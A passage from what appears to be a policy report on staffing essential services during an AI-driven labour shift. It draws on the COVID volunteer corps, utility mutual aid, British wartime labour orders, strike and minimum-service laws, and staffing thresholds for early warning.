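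In January 2021 California needed 3,000 temporary medical workers and had about a third of them, according to KTVU's *California is desperate, but volunteer health corps dwindles* (2021). Of the 95,000 people who had shown interest in the state's Health Corps, only about a third held a valid licence, 4,600 qualified and 850 signed up. The corps had 530 people working in autumn 2020 but only 14 in January, by which time many of the original volunteers had returned to their usual jobs or studies. The state had spent nearly $2.1 million on the programme.

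New York also had trouble placing volunteers quickly. PBS NewsHour's *Call for virus volunteers yields army of health care workers* (2020) reported that the city had 82,000 medical volunteers by April 1, 2020, but few had reached a hospital. In ProPublica's *New York Wants Health Workers to Join the Fight Against COVID-19*, a doctors' representative warned that uncertainty over who would pay volunteers' own medical bills would discourage people from volunteering.

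Volunteers without medical training were plentiful, but there was not enough for them to do. Britain asked for 250,000 people to run errands such as collecting medicines, and 750,000 came forward in six days. Royal Voluntary Service (2020) reported that 384,896 had gone on duty at least once by the end of September. They had completed about a million tasks, fewer than three each. In one week around the start of June, only 45% of those registered for duty were offered a task, according to NHS England's *Volunteers are vital for the future of the NHS*.

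One obstacle to recalling retirees was the risk of dying from COVID-19. In the United States, people aged 65 and over made up 6% of infected health workers but 37% of those who died, according to *Rapid Review on COVID-19, Work-Related Aspects, and Age Differences*. Retirees would not face that danger in an AI transition, though those with large savings or a state income might have less reason to accept a job.

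All this favours a reserve roster, a list of qualified people who have already agreed to be called up. Employers who would use the roster should maintain it, check licences every year and give each person a few paid shifts on the same ward or desk. The US National Disaster Medical System is a partial model. ASPR's *Ready When America Needs Us* (2026) describes its trained teams, which can reinforce hospitals after a disaster. Most members have ordinary jobs, which federal law protects while they are away. But a nurse called up from another hospital leaves a gap there, so a roster helps most when its members are retired or work outside essential services.

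### When every region is short

Electric utilities routinely lend each other staff after storms. A company that needs help asks one of six regional groups, which finds line workers, tree trimmers and damage assessors elsewhere. The Edison Electric Institute's *Understanding the Electric Power Industry's Response and Restoration Process* reports that more than 46,000 workers travelled to the Gulf Coast after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. After Superstorm Sandy cut power to about ten million customers in 2012, 80 companies sent crews. The industry has since agreed to pool all available crews nationally in the worst emergencies.

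Mutual aid between utilities works well for line crews because poles and wires are similar everywhere, but a borrowed control-room operator would first have to learn an unfamiliar network. The agreements are also voluntary, and utilities promise to send crews only when they can spare them.

Suppose ten utilities each have 100 line crews and need 95 on an ordinary day. If a storm hits one of them, the other nine can lend it 45 crews. If all ten lose 8% of their crews to data centres, each has 92, three fewer than it needs, so none can lend any. Pooling crews nationally would then only change which customers wait longest.

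American states sent each other more than 29,000 people between 2016 and 2019 under the Emergency Management Assistance Compact, which recognises professional licences across state lines. But when every state declared an emergency in 2020, they kept their medical staff at home, according to CSG Midwest's *COVID-19 pandemic strained usual interstate resource sharing during emergencies* (2020). In a letter that March, the federal emergency agency, FEMA (2020), told local managers to plan for a response without mutual aid.

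Lending staff became more practical once outbreaks peaked at different times. In July 2020, *Administrator Gaynor's Letter to State Directors and Agencies* asked states past their peak to send doctors and nurses to Arizona, California, Florida, Louisiana and Texas. In an AI transition, building booms could also shift between regions and leave some with crews to lend, but a national income payment would reach every region in the same month.

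Soldiers are another reserve, but a small one for skilled work. During the Omicron wave, for example, 200 were sent to London hospitals. In 2002 and 2003 about 19,000 British military personnel covered for striking firefighters, many of them using fire engines from the 1950s. A few months before the Iraq war, the head of the armed forces warned that this was harming preparations for other operations. Many military medics are part-time reservists who work in civilian hospitals, so calling them up can just move the shortage.

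### Wartime labour direction in Britain

A government can also forbid people to leave their jobs. In May 1940 the British Parliament gave ministers the power to direct anyone to do any work. Ernest Bevin, the Minister of Labour and a former union leader, at first relied mainly on persuasion, but skilled workers kept moving to better-paid jobs.

Under Bevin's first Essential Work Order, of March 1941, workers at covered firms could not resign without an official's permission, and employers could not dismiss them without permission except for serious misconduct. Workers also received a guaranteed weekly wage, and firms had to provide acceptable welfare arrangements. The orders eventually covered about eight million people.

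They reduced turnover but could not make people work willingly. A separate order had banned most strikes, yet miners at Betteshanger colliery in Kent stopped work in January 1942 over pay for a difficult coal seam. Courts jailed three union officials and fined about a thousand miners, almost none of whom paid. The other miners stayed out, so the government released the officials, and the miners won most of what they wanted.

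Compulsion was better at filling jobs that people could learn quickly. From December 1943 the British government used a ballot to send one in ten conscripts to the coal mines after about four weeks' basic training, which would have been too short to train power station engineers.

The job guarantee in Bevin's orders might appeal to a grid operator who fears automation. But most British workers supported the war, and they had a union leader in the cabinet. Operators may be much less willing to give up a better job so that an electricity company can finish automating their work.

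### Limits on forced labour

International law leaves little room for orders to work in peacetime. The ILO's 1930 convention defines forced labour as work that people have not volunteered for and do "under the menace of any penalty". It makes exceptions for emergencies such as war, fire, flood and epidemics. The ILO's experts interpret these as sudden events, and any compulsion must last only as long as the danger. Resignations that build up over three years would be unlikely to qualify, although a blackout they caused might. A second convention, from 1957, bans using forced labour to punish strikers or to mobilise workers for economic development.

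The United States has not ratified the 1930 convention, but its constitution bans involuntary servitude. In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a farmworker who had taken a $15 advance and left before finishing his contract. Employers can sometimes sue for damages when a worker breaks a contract, but a state cannot use criminal law to keep the worker in the job.

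Governments have more freedom to restrict strikes. They may ban strikes in services that meet the ILO's strict test, but workers should then have fast, impartial arbitration. In other services, they may require a minimum level of service if a long strike could cause an acute crisis or if the public depends heavily on the service. Unions should help set the minimum, and an independent body should settle disagreements.

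### Strike bans and minimum service rules

Even a strict ban does not prevent every strike. New York State's Taylor Law prohibits strikes by public employees and docks strikers two days' pay for each day on strike. New York City's subway and bus workers still struck for three days in December 2005. A court fined their union $2.5 million and briefly jailed its president.

Italy's Law 146 of 1990 requires a minimum level of service during strikes. Unions must give at least ten days' notice and say how long the strike will last. They negotiate the minimum with employers, and an independent commission approves it. Since 2000, the commission can also impose a provisional minimum. Trains, for example, run during the morning and evening rush hours. The minimum should not normally exceed half the usual service or require more than a third of the usual staff. These limits are averages, so a control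 room that needs two operators can still have both.

Italy's large union federations supported the law, partly because smaller, more militant unions were disrupting trains and schools. Strikes are still common, but passengers know which trains will run. Ministers can also order strikers back to work in an emergency, and unions accuse them of overusing this power. In November 2023 the transport minister cut part of a general strike from eight hours to four.

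Britain's Strikes (Minimum Service Levels) Act 2023 gave unions much less say. Ministers could set minimum service levels in health, fire services, education, transport, border security and nuclear decommissioning. An employer could issue a "work notice" naming the staff who had to work during a strike. Named staff who went on strike anyway lost protection against dismissal, and a union that did not take reasonable steps to make its members comply could be sued.

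The Conservative government argued that patients and passengers needed a dependable service and that voluntary cover was uneven. The unions replied that they already covered life-threatening emergencies, and that many hospitals were dangerously short of nurses on days without a strike, when no such minimum applied. The government's assessment of an earlier transport bill had warned that workers might respond with other action, such as refusing overtime.

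No employer issued a work notice under Britain's Strikes (Minimum Service Levels) Act 2023. The train company LNER considered issuing one in January 2024, but the drivers' union announced five more days of strikes and LNER dropped the idea. A Labour government repealed the act in December 2025. Britain therefore has no evidence of how well the notices would have worked, though employers evidently thought they weren't worth the conflict.

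### Why a strike rule does not stop resignations

A work notice applied only to employees, so it did not bind someone who had resigned and worked their notice period. Another British law makes it a crime for workers to break an employment contract when they know this will probably endanger life. But a nurse who resigns with the agreed notice does not break the contract, even if the ward then has to close.

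In February 2024 thousands of trainee doctors in South Korea resigned in protest at a plan to admit many more medical students. The government told hospitals not to accept the resignations, ordered the doctors back to work and threatened them with prison and the loss of their licences, but most stayed away. In June it withdrew the orders, and hospitals began to process the resignations. Large numbers of doctors returned only in September 2025, after the government had scrapped the increase in admissions for 2026.

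Finland came close to the same conflict in 2007, when nearly 13,000 nurses signed resignations to win higher pay. Parliament hurriedly passed a law to compel some of them to work, but the two sides agreed on a large pay rise before officials used the law. Like strikers, these nurses and doctors shared a demand that a government could meet, whereas people who leave one at a time have no common demand.

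Longer notice periods are a milder alternative. If a service loses 150 people a year and extends its notice period from one month to six, it will have about 62 more staff once the rule takes full effect. The gain is one-off because the same number still leave each year. A long notice period may also discourage applicants, and staff working out their notice may call in sick.

### What to monitor, and when to act

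A vacancy count or absence rate can look normal until a crew is almost too small. The nursing review found that NHS leaders lacked the data to adjust their plan while it was running. Rohde proposes that companies disclose their training spending and report AI-related job cuts above a set size. Disclosing training spending would help here, but reports of job cuts would not cover a utility whose staff resigned.

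Employers could begin with a projection:

future staff = current staff × (1 − yearly attrition)^years of training + trainees due to qualify

The control room described earlier has 12 operators for two posts. Suppose training takes two years and one trainee is due to qualify. After two years, the room would have about 11 operators at 8% attrition but fewer than ten at 15%, too few to fill both posts even if nobody is ill.

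The thresholds in the table follow from the earlier examples. They are a starting point for services that run day and night, and each service would need to test them against its own records.

| Measure | Early warning | Urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified staff per post | Below 6 | Below 5.5 |
| Projected staff per post after one training lag | Below 6 | Below 5 |
| Yearly attrition | 1.5 times the five-year average | Twice the average |
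| Average weekly hours over a quarter | Above 44 | Above 54 |
| Share of staff who could retire within one training lag | Above 20% | Above 33% |
| Trainees due to qualify, compared with expected leavers | Fewer than the leavers | Fewer than half |

Attrition is a poor warning sign for a single small crew. A crew of 12 operators with a normal annual attrition rate of 8% will lose two or more people in about one year out of four by chance. In a service with 1,000 staff, a rise from 80 departures to 120 is very unlikely to be chance. Regulators should therefore combine attrition figures from many sites but check the number of staff per post at each site.

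Besides counting staff, planners need to test their skills. Gan and Gan suggest giving staff unfamiliar cases without their usual software, and recording false alarms as well as missed errors. The equivalent for a reserve roster is an unannounced call-up to count how many people answer, arrive and still hold a valid licence.

Private companies own most American infrastructure, so a regulator would probably need legal power to collect these figures. It should keep each site's details confidential, because they would show an attacker which control rooms were weakest. Unions would have a fair claim to see them, since their members work the extra hours.

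| Time before it helps | Measures |
|---|---|
| Days | Overtime, postponing work that can wait, calling up people with current licences, borrowing crews |
| Months | Retention payments, refresher courses for returners, support staff to take over paperwork |
| Years | More instructors and training places, newly qualified specialists, equipment that needs a smaller crew |

Managers should respond to an early warning by starting the slowest measures first, even while the rota is full. At 15% annual attrition, the control room with 12 operators will have about ten after a year. If managers wait until then to recruit extra trainees, only about eight operators will be left when the first trainee qualifies.
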